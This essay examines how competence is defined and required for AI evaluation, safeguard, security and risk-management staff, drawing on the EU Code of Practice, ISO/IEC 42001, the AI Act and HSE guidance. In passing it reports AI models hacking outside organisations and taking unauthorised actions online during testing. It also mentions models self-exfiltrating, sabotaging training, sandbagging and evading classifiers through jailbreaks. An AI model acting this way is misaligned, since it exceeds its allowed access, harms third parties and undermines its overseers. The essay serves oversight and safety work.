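# Competence in AI safety, security and risk-management teams, and the use of outside experts

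## The work these teams do and what competence means

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, employ people to find out what harm a new model could do and to keep the risk within limits. Some test models, while others build safeguards, guard against theft from the company's computers, or advise its leaders on whether the remaining risk is low enough to take. The companies also bring in outsiders, such as virologists, nuclear specialists and testing organisations. How far anyone can rely on this work depends on the competence of those doing it, which is hard to judge from job titles or degrees alone.

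All of this work helps the company decide whether it may offer a model to the public. In November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, paused the general release of new frontier models (the most advanced of their generation) because its misuse classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for signs of misuse, fell short of the standard it thought such models need (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one model while it continued testing. Johnson ties the release pause to a six-week delay, but the delay seems to be a separate decision. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that it applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, for a later model, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release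 of advanced AI models to improve safety* also treats the pause and the delay separately.

### The judgements behind a release

A release decision rests on several judgements, and one person is rarely good at all of them. The EU Code of Practice sets out these judgements in order and in detail. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote its safety and security chapter for the few companies with the most advanced models (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). The Code is voluntary and dates from July 2025, and its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

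If the new model is good at biology, the company first needs a test result. A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do or can be made to do. Evaluators might give the model laboratory problems, or run a study in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift, or how much using the model increases a person's ability to complete the task. A low score may only mean that the evaluators prompted the model poorly, so they also do elicitation, the technical work of bringing out a model's full capability with better prompts, extra tools or further training. Signatories of the Code commit to elicit capabilities at least as well as the relevant wrongdoers could. Even then, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a test measures behaviour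 only in the situations that the evaluators chose.

Turning the score into an estimate of harm requires risk modelling, which means setting out the steps by which the model could contribute to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe each is. A biological attack, one of the dangers grouped as CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), involves designing the weapon, acquiring materials, producing it and releasing it. A test of laboratory knowledge is relevant to some of these steps and barely relevant to others. Estimating how many people would try, and where they would fail, requires knowledge of laboratories, suppliers and criminals. Under the Code, the final estimate may be a word such as "moderate", a cell in a matrix of probability and impact, or a percentage range set against a range of damage in euros.

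Security has to be judged separately from the biology score. A thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can try to strip out the safeguards and run it without any classifier. Signatories therefore name the attackers they intend to withstand. They must consider, among others, a non-state group roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals that has several months, up to €1 million and major attack infrastructure already in place, but no prior access to the company. People who know how intrusions happen should judge whether the defences would hold against such a group.

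Then someone must decide whether the risk is acceptable. Signatories compare their findings with criteria they fixed beforehand, leaving a safety margin for mistakes such as weak elicitation or safeguards that attackers get around. If the risk doesn't meet the criteria, they withhold or restrict the model, improve the protections and assess it again. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers choose the level of risk they will accept, although fixing it early stops them from changing it to suit a launch. Deciding what is acceptable is therefore partly a choice about how much risk to impose on other people, which test results cannot settle. The person making that choice still has to understand the test, the harm estimate and the security assessment well enough to know how wrong each might be.

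### Competence

Regulators of older hazardous industries have had to define competence for people whose mistakes can kill, and their definitions carry over well to AI. *What is competence?*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines it as a person's combined training, skills, experience and knowledge, and their ability to apply them to perform a task safely. *Rail staff competence*, from Britain's rail regulator, ORR, adds that a competent person works to an agreed standard regularly, so one good result is not enough. The quality-management standard ISO 9000:2015, as quoted in ERA's *Competence* for European railways, defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". Taken together, these definitions describe competence as the demonstrated ability to apply knowledge and skill to a defined task at the required standard.

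Because the definition includes a task, nobody is competent in general. HSE's *Managing competence for safety-related systems* (2007), written with two professional engineering and computing bodies, gives the example of a software developer who is competent to work on a vehicle's engine management system. That developer may not know how a computer-based suspension system fails, and until they do, they are not fully competent to write software for one. Skill in simple wiring, by contrast, transfers almost completely from one job to the next. AI testing is probably closer to the software example. An engineer who has spent two years measuring how well models write code knows a great deal about running evaluations, but may not know which wrong answer about a pathogen would stop an attacker.

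A qualification is only evidence of competence, although a note to the ISO definition records that people sometimes call demonstrated competence "qualification". HSE advises employers to use certificates to reduce the effort of their own assessment, never to replace it. Its guidance includes a sample assessment of an invented "John Smith", who presents a sound control design for a car plant. The assessor records him as an experienced software designer with "no specific expertise in shutdown system design". His would be the wrong experience for a job on an emergency shutdown system at a chemical works. The indicative qualifications that the EU Code of Practice lists for evaluation teams, such as a doctorate or three years of relevant work, need the same care.

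Headcount is an even weaker sign of competence. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, after moving dozens who came mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning (training by reward), pretraining and inference (running the finished model). A company in a race gives up a lot by doing this, so it is good evidence of the company's priorities. Some of the skills surely transfer, since people who train models should be good at elicitation. They would still have to show, on the task itself, that they can judge how well a classifier withstands a determined attacker. The Code treats staff numbers similarly, listing human resources as one item alongside money, computing power and access to information.

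HSE wants the person who runs a company's system for managing competence to have both sufficient competence and senior authority. It names the two separately because a person can have one without the other. For example, a chief executive can stop a release without being able to interpret an evaluation, while the virologist who can interpret it usually lacks that authority. HSE's guidance also expects competence of managers who contribute to safety mainly through financial and commercial decisions. HSE's *Why is competence important?* counts poor management of competence among the causes of the disasters at Esso's Longford gas plant and BP's Texas City refinery.

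HSE's list for individuals also includes a less technical item, which is appreciating one's own limitations and being willing to point them out. Staff whose findings can delay a product may find it harder to point out their limitations than to recognize them.

A team's competence can be greater or less than the sum of its members' competence. HSE tells employers to set requirements for the team as a whole as well as for each role in it, and signatories of the EU Code of Practice commit to evaluation teams that combine technical expertise with knowledge of the field in which the harm would occur. For example, a virologist might write the questions for a biology test and an engineer might run them on a model. If the model declines to answer a third of the questions and the engineer's software marks each refusal as a failure, the virologist, who sees only the total, may conclude that the model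 knows little. Both did their own jobs properly, but the score is too low because neither was responsible for distinguishing refusals from ignorance. The score can just as easily be too high, if the engineer accepts a fluent answer that the virologist would have rejected immediately.

### The groups of staff

Developers divide the work differently, and one person in a small company may do several parts, but it is useful to distinguish five groups.

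Model evaluation staff design, run and interpret the tests. Much of their work is red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. They examine what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that when OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, the company spoke of balancing the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Evaluators also have to keep the model inside the test. KTVU reports that Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three outside organisations. A badly built test, which a few years ago would have given a wrong number, can now harm a third party, so building a secure test environment has become part of the evaluator's job.

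Safety mitigation staff build safeguards meant to keep the model's abilities from causing harm. They filter training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, build classifiers and widen access to the model in stages. Their safeguards have to work against people trying to defeat them, for example by jailbreaking (wording a request to get around the model's refusals). Anthropic's release pause began with a shortfall in this group's work.

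Security staff protect the weights and the company's systems from outsiders and insiders. Under the Code, an "insider" can be an AI model that tries to copy itself out or sabotage training. The workload can be large; Mathur reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Risk management staff turn the other groups' results into scenarios, estimates and a recommendation. They also maintain the company's acceptance criteria and justify the decision in writing. Signatories give the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, a detailed justification that includes the conditions under which it would no longer hold.

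Internal auditors check whether the other teams did what the company promised, and report to the board. They do none of the testing or estimating themselves. The Code distinguishes between whether staff followed the company's safety framework and whether the framework suits the risks. An auditor with no AI background can often answer the first question from records, but the second needs somebody who understands the risks.

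### Who does what under Measure 8.1

Measure 8.1 of the EU Code of Practice divides risk management into four responsibilities. Signatories may arrange them to suit their structure, but a company that follows the arrangement below is presumed to have fulfilled the measure.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising the company's processes for assessing and reducing risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body |
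| Ownership | Managing the risks themselves and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or of product, and the managers below them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with the processes and checking them, including conducting risk assessments | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development |
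| Assurance | Telling the board whether the processes are adequate | A person such as the head of internal audit, with outside assurance as appropriate |

In a release decision, the head of product owns the risk and very likely wants the launch. The risk is deliberately assigned to the head of product because the people who create a risk can most directly reduce it. The chief risk officer's staff, who have no product of their own to ship, assess the risk. The auditors report on whether the process worked, and the board committee oversees all of this work.

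The measure does not specify whom the evaluators report to. If they report to the head of research, they work close to the people who know the model best, which probably makes their tests better informed. They could instead report to the chief risk officer, where they would probably write franker reports because they are under less pressure to meet the launch date. Samwald and colleagues give some weight to frankness elsewhere, listing sufficient independence for risk assessment staff as a sign of a healthy risk culture.

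Measure 8.1 allocates authority but contains very little about competence beyond requiring risk owners to be "suitable" members of management. Read literally, it would allow a company to appoint a chief risk officer who cannot understand an evaluation report.

### Missing knowledge and missing independence

Developers bring in outsiders for two reasons, which are easily confused. One is that their staff do not know enough, for example because nobody in the company has worked with nerve agents. The developer then needs a domain expert, a person with deep knowledge of the field in which the harm could occur. The other reason is independence. Even knowledgeable staff work for the company whose product is at stake, which gives others reason to discount their verdict. For this, the developer needs someone who can reach an unwelcome conclusion without suffering for it. The Code defines an independent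 external party as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free from its control in reaching conclusions.

An outsider can have relevant knowledge or independence without having both. A retired weapons chemist who lives on consulting fees from the developer brings knowledge but little independence. An accounting firm with no other business from the developer is independent but may be unable to tell a dangerous answer from a harmless one. Internal auditors are only partly independent, since they work separately from the product teams but are paid by the same company. Samwald and colleagues address both reasons for using outsiders. Signatories commit to independent model evaluations in addition to their own, with some exceptions, but to independent security checks only where internal expertise is inadequate. The security rule is odder, because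 skilled internal staff are still not independent of their employer.

Anthropic's newer arrangement is harder to classify. Johnson reports that the company has embedded evaluators from METR and SecureBio, two organisations that specialise in testing AI models, and from the consulting firm Accenture, with "employee-like access" to its models. This access should help the evaluators learn more, since they can see how a test was run instead of reading a summary. It does not make them independent, because independence depends on who pays them, who can end the arrangement and who controls what they publish. Long daily contact with the people under review could also weaken their independence.

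Specialist outsiders may also lack competence at a particular task. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that its Muse model had hacked another company, and blamed a "misconfiguration" during cybersecurity testing by Irregular, a start-up that specialises in AI security. Meta has an interest in this account, but if it is right, a firm with relevant expertise failed at one part of the job, keeping the model off the internet, and Meta's own staff did not catch the error in time.

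## What law and standards require of staff

Nobody needs a licence to test an advanced AI model, estimate its risks or protect its weights. A company's duties concerning these staff come from a few laws, voluntary codes and management standards, most of which apply to many companies besides frontier developers. The most specific text is Appendix 3.4 of the EU Code of Practice, which covers only evaluation teams. The EU's AI Act is binding, but its staffing rules mostly concern other workers. Three further texts are voluntary: ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI; the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency; and the British government's code on AI security.

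| Provision | Who is bound | Proof | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Appendix 3.4 (evaluation teams) | Companies that signed the safety and security chapter | Records, if the AI Office requests them | No penalty under the Code itself; the AI Office can investigate whether the company broke the AI Act |
| EU Code, Measure 8.2 (resources) and Appendix 4.4 (insider-threat training) | The same companies | The same records, plus a description of security measures in the report to the AI Office | As above |
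| AI Act, Article 4 (AI literacy) | Providers and deployers of AI systems | No set form; usually training records | Fines from the AI Office for some developers, national penalties for other companies |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) (human oversight) | Organisations that use high-risk AI systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | No set form | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| ISO/IEC 42001, clause 7.2 (competence) | Organisations that choose to follow the standard | Documented evidence of competence | A certification body can refuse or withdraw the certificate |
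| NIST framework | Nobody | The organisation's own documentation | Nothing |
| UK AI security code | Nobody | No set form | Nothing under the code itself |

### Evaluation teams under Appendix 3.4

Appendix 3.4 contains the commitment to combine technical expertise and domain knowledge in each evaluation team. Signatories have to examine at least four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of people. A team that is well qualified to test for one of these may be unqualified to test for another. Samwald and colleagues list three kinds of "indicative qualifications" for the two halves of the team's expertise:

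- a doctorate, peer-reviewed and recognised publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk;
- having designed or developed an evaluation method for the risk that is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years of work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is young, equivalent experience from studying it or from work with directly transferable knowledge.

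The commitment is to have the two kinds of expertise. The list is only "indicative", meaning that it shows what would normally count as a sign of them. A company could argue that a self-taught specialist in jailbreaking has the expertise without anything on the list, and the AI Office could argue equally well that a team with three doctorates lacks it.

Any one item on the list is enough, because the items are joined by "or". The same list covers technical expertise "and/or" domain knowledge, so a company doesn't have to show a qualification of each kind. Samwald and colleagues don't specify how many team members need a qualification, or whether one person can supply both kinds of expertise. A virologist who programs well might therefore qualify a team whose other members have none of the listed qualifications. They also don't define "equivalent" or say how recent or how good the experience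 must be, so three years of poor work that ended in 2015 would still count.

Appendix 3.4 applies only to the full risk assessment that signatories carry out before they put a model on the market and again after certain changes. Between these assessments, they run what the Code calls lighter-touch evaluations, often automated, at trigger points such as a set amount of training computation. These evaluations need not follow the appendix, so the people who run them and read the results don't need a listed qualification. This exemption is understandable because a company can't assemble its virologists for every training checkpoint, but the lighter tests help decide whether a full assessment is due, and someone who misreads a result could long delay the qualified team's involvement.

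Signatories have to prove little of this. Their Model Report to the AI Office must describe the access and other resources they gave their own evaluators, but need not give the evaluators' qualifications. If they engaged an independent external evaluator, they must explain that choice using the qualification criteria for such evaluators. The AI Office would have to ask about internal staff, which it can do because signatories keep track of their processes and key decisions so that they can show adherence on request.

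These staffing requirements have limited legal force. Article 55 of the AI Act obliges providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but does not specify who should do it. Signing the Code is one way to demonstrate compliance. CSET describes the benefit as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code complies with the Act. Samwald and colleagues write more cautiously that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Their account is closer to the Act, which lets companies rely on a code for the time being but ties the presumption to harmonised standards. European standards bodies write these at the Commission's request.

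If the AI Office found an unqualified team, it could investigate whether the company's evaluations met Article 55, although breaching Appendix 3.4 is not an offence in itself. Under Article 101, fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### A team that passes on paper

Suppose that an invented company forms a team of four to test whether its new model could help someone to make a biological weapon.

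| Member | Background | Qualification under Appendix 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Virologist | Doctorate in viral genetics, all of it computer analysis | Doctorate |
| Test designer | Co-wrote a published and widely used set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous pathogens | Evaluation method |
| Engineer | Four years of building and testing language models | Three years of work, if general model testing counts as directly relevant to the risk |
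| Policy analyst | Three years in the biosecurity unit of a health ministry | Three years of work |

This team is strong on paper. Every member meets at least one item on the list, though it might have been enough for one or two to do so, and together they cover both technical expertise and biology.

The company now wants to know whether the model can help a beginner whose laboratory work has gone wrong, since such failures could be what stops most amateurs. The team gives the model 100 descriptions of failed virus cultures and asks what to do next. The virologist and the test designer mark the answers separately and accept 80 as useful. But neither has ever grown a virus, so they can tell whether the model has named a real gene or chemical, but not whether its advice would save the culture. Someone with years of laboratory experience might accept only 50 of those 80, because the other 30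 sound plausible but are nonsense. That person might also accept some answers the team rejected, such as a crude trick that works but isn't in any textbook. So the team doesn't know whether its score is too high or too low, or by how much.

The usual quality checks would not necessarily reveal that markers lack a skill they need. Samwald and colleagues mention reporting how often markers agree as one way to show that results are sound. Agreement on 92 answers out of 100 would look reassuring, but people who lack the same skill tend to be misled by the same things, so the two markers could be making the same mistakes.

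One can argue that the team fails Appendix 3.4 after all. The main commitment is to *relevant* domain knowledge, the relevant knowledge for this test is practical virology, and signatories accept that the Code should be interpreted in light of its purpose. A regulator would naturally take this view after an accident. But a company that treats the list as a checklist would conclude beforehand that its team passes, and it would have a decent case based on the wording.

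If a laboratory technician with three years' experience growing viruses but no doctorate replaced the virologist, the team would still pass by the same count. Appendix 3.4 does not distinguish between the two teams, although only the one with the technician can mark the answers.

### Risk managers and security staff

The Code contains no comparable list for staff outside the evaluation teams. Under Measure 8.2, a company's management bodies oversee the allocation of appropriate resources, including staff, to those responsible for managing risk. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, so a company that hired risk managers who could not understand an evaluation report would arguably be in breach. But the measure does not describe what a risk manager needs to know.

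The Code (Samwald et al.) is much stricter about methods than about people. Signatories must use risk modelling methods that are at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of the field, beyond accepted best practice. In practice, using such methods takes a capable person, so the Code indirectly requires competence. That requirement is weak, because a company can name an advanced method in its report far more easily than it can show that the person who applied it chose sensible numbers. It is also odd that the Code lists indicative qualifications only for testers, since estimating harm seems to leave more room for personal judgement than running a test does.

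Security staff are in a similar position. The one training provision is in Appendix 4.4, where signatories undertake to raise awareness of insider threats through training on how to recognise and report them. Nobody has specified who attends, how often, or whether they have to pass a test. A company may replace the training with another measure if that measure achieves the same awareness and the company justifies the change to the AI Office. The same appendix includes background checks on people who could get access to unreleased model weights, and Appendix 4.5 adds periodic integrity testing of personnel. These measures help establish whether someone is trustworthy, but they don't test whether that person can detect an intrusion.

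The Code requires a company to obtain independent security reviews only if its internal expertise is inadequate, but it sets no criteria for adequacy and leaves the judgement to the company. A weak security team is probably worse than a strong one at recognising that it needs help, so the rule is least reliable in the companies that need it most. The Code has no provision on the qualifications of staff who build classifiers and train models to refuse requests.

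### ISO/IEC 42001, clause 7.2

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out a four-step procedure for an organisation to work out what its people need to be able to do, and does not list qualifications. The clause containing this procedure is nearly identical to those in ISO's standards for quality and information security, so auditors have long experience with it.

The organisation **determines** what competence people need if their work affects its AI performance. This covers everyone who works under its control, including contractors. Our invented company would have to start with the task, judging advice about failed virus cultures, and record that it requires experience of growing viruses. Appendix 3.4 does not include this step, which is where the biology team went wrong.

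The organisation **ensures** that these people are competent on the basis of appropriate education, training or experience. This step also uses "or", but the word causes less of a problem here because the organisation now has its own list of needs to compare people with. For example, a doctorate in viral genetics would not meet a listed need for competence in growing viruses.

Where someone lacks the necessary competence, the organisation must act to acquire it and then evaluate whether the action worked. A note to the clause gives training, mentoring, reassignment, hiring and contracting as examples. The company could hire the technician or engage an outside virologist for the marking. If it sent its own virologist on a two-week laboratory course instead, it would have to check afterwards whether she could tell good advice from bad, and an attendance certificate would not be enough to show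 that.

The organisation must keep appropriate records as evidence of staff competence. A degree certificate could serve, but a record of a supervised marking exercise would be much more informative.

The weakness is that the company itself writes the list in the first step. If nobody there realises that marking these answers takes bench experience, the remaining steps will still go smoothly and the records will be in order. An auditor would need to know some virology to notice the omission, and certification auditors usually work across many industries. The clause is therefore much better at making a company act on gaps it has recognised than at dealing with those it has missed.

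Following the standard is voluntary, though a customer can make it a condition of a contract. A company that wants a certificate has an accredited certification body audit it. If the auditor finds a serious failure to meet the clause, the company must correct it before it can be certified, and a company that is already certified can lose its certificate if a failure persists at a later audit. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. The certificate is evidence that Anthropic has a working procedure for managing competence, but it gives an outsider little evidence about whether any particular evaluator is good.

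### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

Article 4 of the AI Act is the staffing rule that applies most widely, and the EU has recently weakened it. It covers AI literacy, which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding that let people deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The original article required companies to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of literacy among staff and others who operate or use AI systems on their behalf. Under the new wording, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints beside the old, companies must take measures "to support the development of" literacy but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual.

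The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the change and entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to its preamble, a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and placed an extra burden on small ones in particular. These are fair reasons to relax the duty for a bakery that uses a chatbot to answer customers, but they are much less persuasive for a company that builds frontier models. The article treats both alike, except that each must take account of its staff's knowledge and the context in which they use AI.

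Even before the change, companies had to do little to prove that their staff were AI-literate. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the European Commission's guidance did not oblige them to measure what employees know. CMS, another law firm, advised companies to keep records of training sessions and workshops but said that formal certification was not needed (*European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*). Since the new wording is weaker, such records should still be enough. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

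The European Parliament and Council softened the literacy duty in the Omnibus, but the same regulation exposes frontier developers to fines for breaching it. Cabral (2025) pointed out that the AI Act's list of fines omitted Article 4, so a company could not be fined under the Act for neglecting literacy alone, although member states could add their own penalties. This is still true for most companies. But the Omnibus makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, which would include ChatGPT and Claude. The office may fine breaches of any provision that applies to those systems, including provisions missing from the original list. The ceiling is the same €15 million or 3% of turnover.

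A large fine over AI literacy alone seems very unlikely. A company would have to take almost no measures to incur one, since an employee's failure to learn doesn't by itself put the company at fault. The literacy requirement may not cover the staff who matter most here, because Article 2(8) excludes the testing of AI systems and models before they go on the market, which is when evaluators do much of their work. Even if it does cover them, a short course on how chatbots make mistakes might satisfy it without helping anyone grade a model's answer about virus cultures.

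Article 26(2) is much more demanding. It requires anyone who uses a high-risk AI system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. High-risk systems include many of those that employers use to screen job applicants. The Omnibus kept this wording but postponed the start date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, as in recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for those connected with regulated products, such as medical devices. According to Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act*, breaches of Article 26 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, with the lower of the two applying to small and medium-sized companies.

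The Act doesn't define "necessary competence", though the Omnibus adds a requirement that the Commission issue guidelines on Article 26. The article at least distinguishes between competence, training and authority, which the Code's staffing provisions mostly fail to do. But it binds a frontier developer only when the developer itself uses a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants. Rather perversely, EU law will require competence, training and authority of the person who supervises recruitment software, but has no equivalent rule for the person who decides whether a model might help to cause an epidemic.

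### NIST and the British security code

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses AI. The framework lists outcomes that an organisation should aim for, several of which concern staff. One is that personnel and partners receive training in AI risk management so that they can carry out their duties. Another is that teams with a range of disciplines, experience and expertise inform decisions about risk. A third is that regular assessments involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both.

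Another outcome in the NIST framework, closer to HSE's understanding of competence, is that organisations define, assess and document processes for the proficiency of operators and practitioners, along with relevant technical standards and certifications. Assessing proficiency requires looking at what people can do, not just counting their years of work. But NIST sets no level of proficiency that they must reach, and organisations may choose which outcomes to pursue. A developer could give everybody a one-hour course and report that it follows the framework, and nobody could contradict it.

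The first principle of the British government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, covers awareness of threats. It applies mainly to developers, organisations that operate AI systems and those that control the data. They are to include AI security in their cybersecurity training, keep the content up to date and tailor it to each person's role. All staff are to stay aware of new AI-related threats. Developers are also to be trained in secure coding and system design specific to AI.

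This is much more than the insider-threat training in the EU Code. A company that followed both would at least have engineers who had heard how an attacker might poison training data or trick a model into leaking information. But the British code is still about training, which is only one of the ways people become competent. A company could deliver every session and never find out whether its engineers write safer code as a result. The code uses the word "shall" throughout, but it is voluntary and carries no penalty.

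### What developers commit to themselves

Frontier developers also publish their own safety frameworks, which could be stricter than the law. METR (2025) released a template framework, based on the EU Code, that any developer may copy. It has a section headed "Qualified model evaluation teams", so a commitment to have such teams is not hard to write. METR presents the text as example language and notes that it does not necessarily represent an ideal framework. The template isn't evidence that any company has made the commitment.

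The best-known frameworks have concentrated on describing roles. The 2025 editions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gave important duties to a Responsible Scaling Officer and a Safety Advisory Group respectively, but set no minimum requirements for the degrees, experience or test results of the people in these positions. Readers can learn from these documents who reviews the evidence before a release, but not whether the reviewers understand it.

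The EU Code (Samwald et al.) does little to change this. It requires a signatory's framework to set out its criteria for acceptable risk and how it allocates responsibility, among other things, but not staff qualifications. Signatories need only publish a summary of the framework, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted Appendix 3.4 when they signed the Code. That is probably their firmest public commitment on the quality of evaluators, though it leaves them latitude.

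### Whether fixed criteria would be better

The EU could remove the latitude by requiring, for example, that every biological evaluation team include someone with a doctorate in a relevant field and someone with three years of experience in testing models, with no equivalents accepted. The main argument for this is that a company preparing a launch has a strong incentive to conclude that its existing staff are competent. An outsider can verify a doctorate in a few minutes, but would need weeks inside the company to challenge a claim that its team is "appropriate". Fixed criteria would also let the AI Office compare companies, and would at least exclude teams in which nobody has studied the subject.

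The objection to fixed criteria is that they favour credentials in a field too young to have good ones. Few people have tested frontier models for long, and experience with models from three years ago may be of limited use today. Some of the best jailbreakers learned outside universities. A strict rule would exclude them while admitting a virologist who has never grown a virus. It could also encourage companies to hire people with doctorates just to make their reports look better. Unless credentials predict performance well, which is doubtful for work this new, the rule would keep out good evaluators and do little for safety.

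This objection seems strong for technical expertise and fairly weak for domain knowledge. Virology, chemistry and nuclear engineering are old fields, in which a doctorate or several years in a laboratory reliably indicates that somebody knows certain things. That knowledge may not be right for the test, but this is a problem of matching people to tasks, which neither a stricter nor a looser list of degrees would solve. No old discipline covers loss of control over a model, so the allowance for young fields is clearly needed there. Samwald and colleagues accept "equivalent research or engineering experience" for every risk, including those for which companies could reasonably be expected to find somebody with a conventional background.

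A better rule would probably specify the tasks and leave the credentials open. For each risk, the AI Office could publish a list of the judgements an evaluation team must make, such as whether a model's laboratory advice would work or whether a model is deliberately underperforming. Signatories would then name the person who makes each judgement and give evidence that the person is able to make it. A doctorate would be acceptable evidence for some judgements and useless for others. This is roughly the procedure in ISO/IEC 42001, except that the AI Office would write the list instead of the company. The drawback is that the AI Office would need enough expertise to write the list and revise it as models change.

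A smaller improvement would need no new criteria. Signatories already have to justify their choice of outside evaluators by the evaluators' qualifications. They could do the same for their own teams in about a page of the Model Report, without naming individuals. The invented company would then have had to write that nobody marking its answers about virus cultures had ever grown a virus, and someone might have noticed this lack of experience before the AI Office did.

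## The knowledge and skills each team needs

Before a developer can describe a team's qualifications, it has to work out what the team's members must be able to do. A practical way is to ask, for each skill, what mistake would follow if nobody on the team had it. By that test, statistics matters more for evaluators than you would guess from their job advertisements, and reading through failed test runs matters more than almost any other skill.

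### Model evaluation staff

An evaluator's most dangerous mistake is probably to score a model too low, which can easily happen when elicitation is poor. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, an evaluator who lets it try once will most likely record a failure, while one who lets it try 20 times has about an 88% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰), assuming the attempts are independent. Which result matters depends on what a wrongdoer could do with 20 answers that are mostly wrong. A hacker can run each piece of code and keep the one that works, whereas a person following laboratory advice may need weeks to discover that it was bad. Elicitation therefore takes skill with models and some idea of how an attacker would use the answers.

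Software faults lower scores too. Suppose a model attempts 120 programming tasks and solves 36 of them, or 30%, but a bug in the test software cuts off 40 sessions before the model has finished. The model solved 45% of the 80 tasks that ran to the end, but that figure is unreliable too, because the bug cut off long sessions, which were probably on the harder tasks. The evaluators have to fix the bug and run those 40 tasks again. They will find the bug only if one of them reads the records of failed sessions, which is dull work and easy to skip when the total score looks plausible.

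Evaluators also need enough network engineering skill to contain a model, and enough imagination to foresee what it will do with the access they allow. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the Claude models that hacked the three outside organisations could reach the internet because a test environment run by another company was misconfigured. Better engineering might have prevented this. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the internet, but the testers had given it access deliberately, so there was no configuration error for an engineer to find.

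Experimental design and statistics matter most in uplift studies, where the subjects are people. In a hypothetical study, five of 20 volunteers complete a laboratory task with the model's help, and two of 20 complete it without. The difference is 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −8 to +38. An evaluator who knows little statistics might report "no significant uplift", and a hurried executive would read this as no uplift, although the study was too small to tell. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 10% and 25%, the team would need about 100 people in each group. The design can also be flawed. If the group without the model can't use a search engine either, the study won't show how much the model adds beyond what people could find online.

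OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*, a now-closed job listing, describes most of this work well. The researcher would be responsible for the scientific validity of the company's capability evaluations, choose the data and the marking rules, and keep old tests from breaking unnoticed. OpenAI asked for a background in machine-learning engineering or a similar technical field. It didn't mention statistics, perhaps because it assumed that people with this background know enough statistics, but many machine-learning researchers have never run an experiment on human volunteers.

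### Safety mitigation staff

People who build safeguards need to understand both machine learning and the statistics of rare events. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, ten of them from people who want a weapon, and its classifier catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags one in a thousand innocent requests. It will flag about 1,009 requests a day, of which fewer than 1% are dangerous. A team that reports only the 90% detection rate overlooks the work of separating nine dangerous requests from about a thousand innocent ones, sent by people such as chemistry students and novelists.

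At Anthropic, enforcement analysts do part of this sorting. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026) describes an analyst who reads real conversations with the model and quickly decides whether they show benign research or a credible attempt at harm.

The other necessary skill is adversarial testing. A team that can train a classifier but cannot attack one will tend to test it on requests like those it was trained on. A high score then shows little about how the classifier would handle someone who splits a question into harmless parts or asks it in another language. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* listing includes designing red-teaming for the whole system of safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* mentions familiarity with adversarial attacks. A 2025 recruitment post, *come work on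 dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, called for a strong machine-learning background and "no specific safety experience". This seems fine for building a classifier but riskier for testing one, because builders tend to try the attacks they already had in mind.

Some mitigation staff protect against the model itself. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* distinguishes safeguards, which prevent people from using models dangerously, from alignment, which is meant to ensure that models don't cause harm on their own. The methods overlap, but someone good at spotting malicious users may not know how to test whether a model behaves differently when unobserved.

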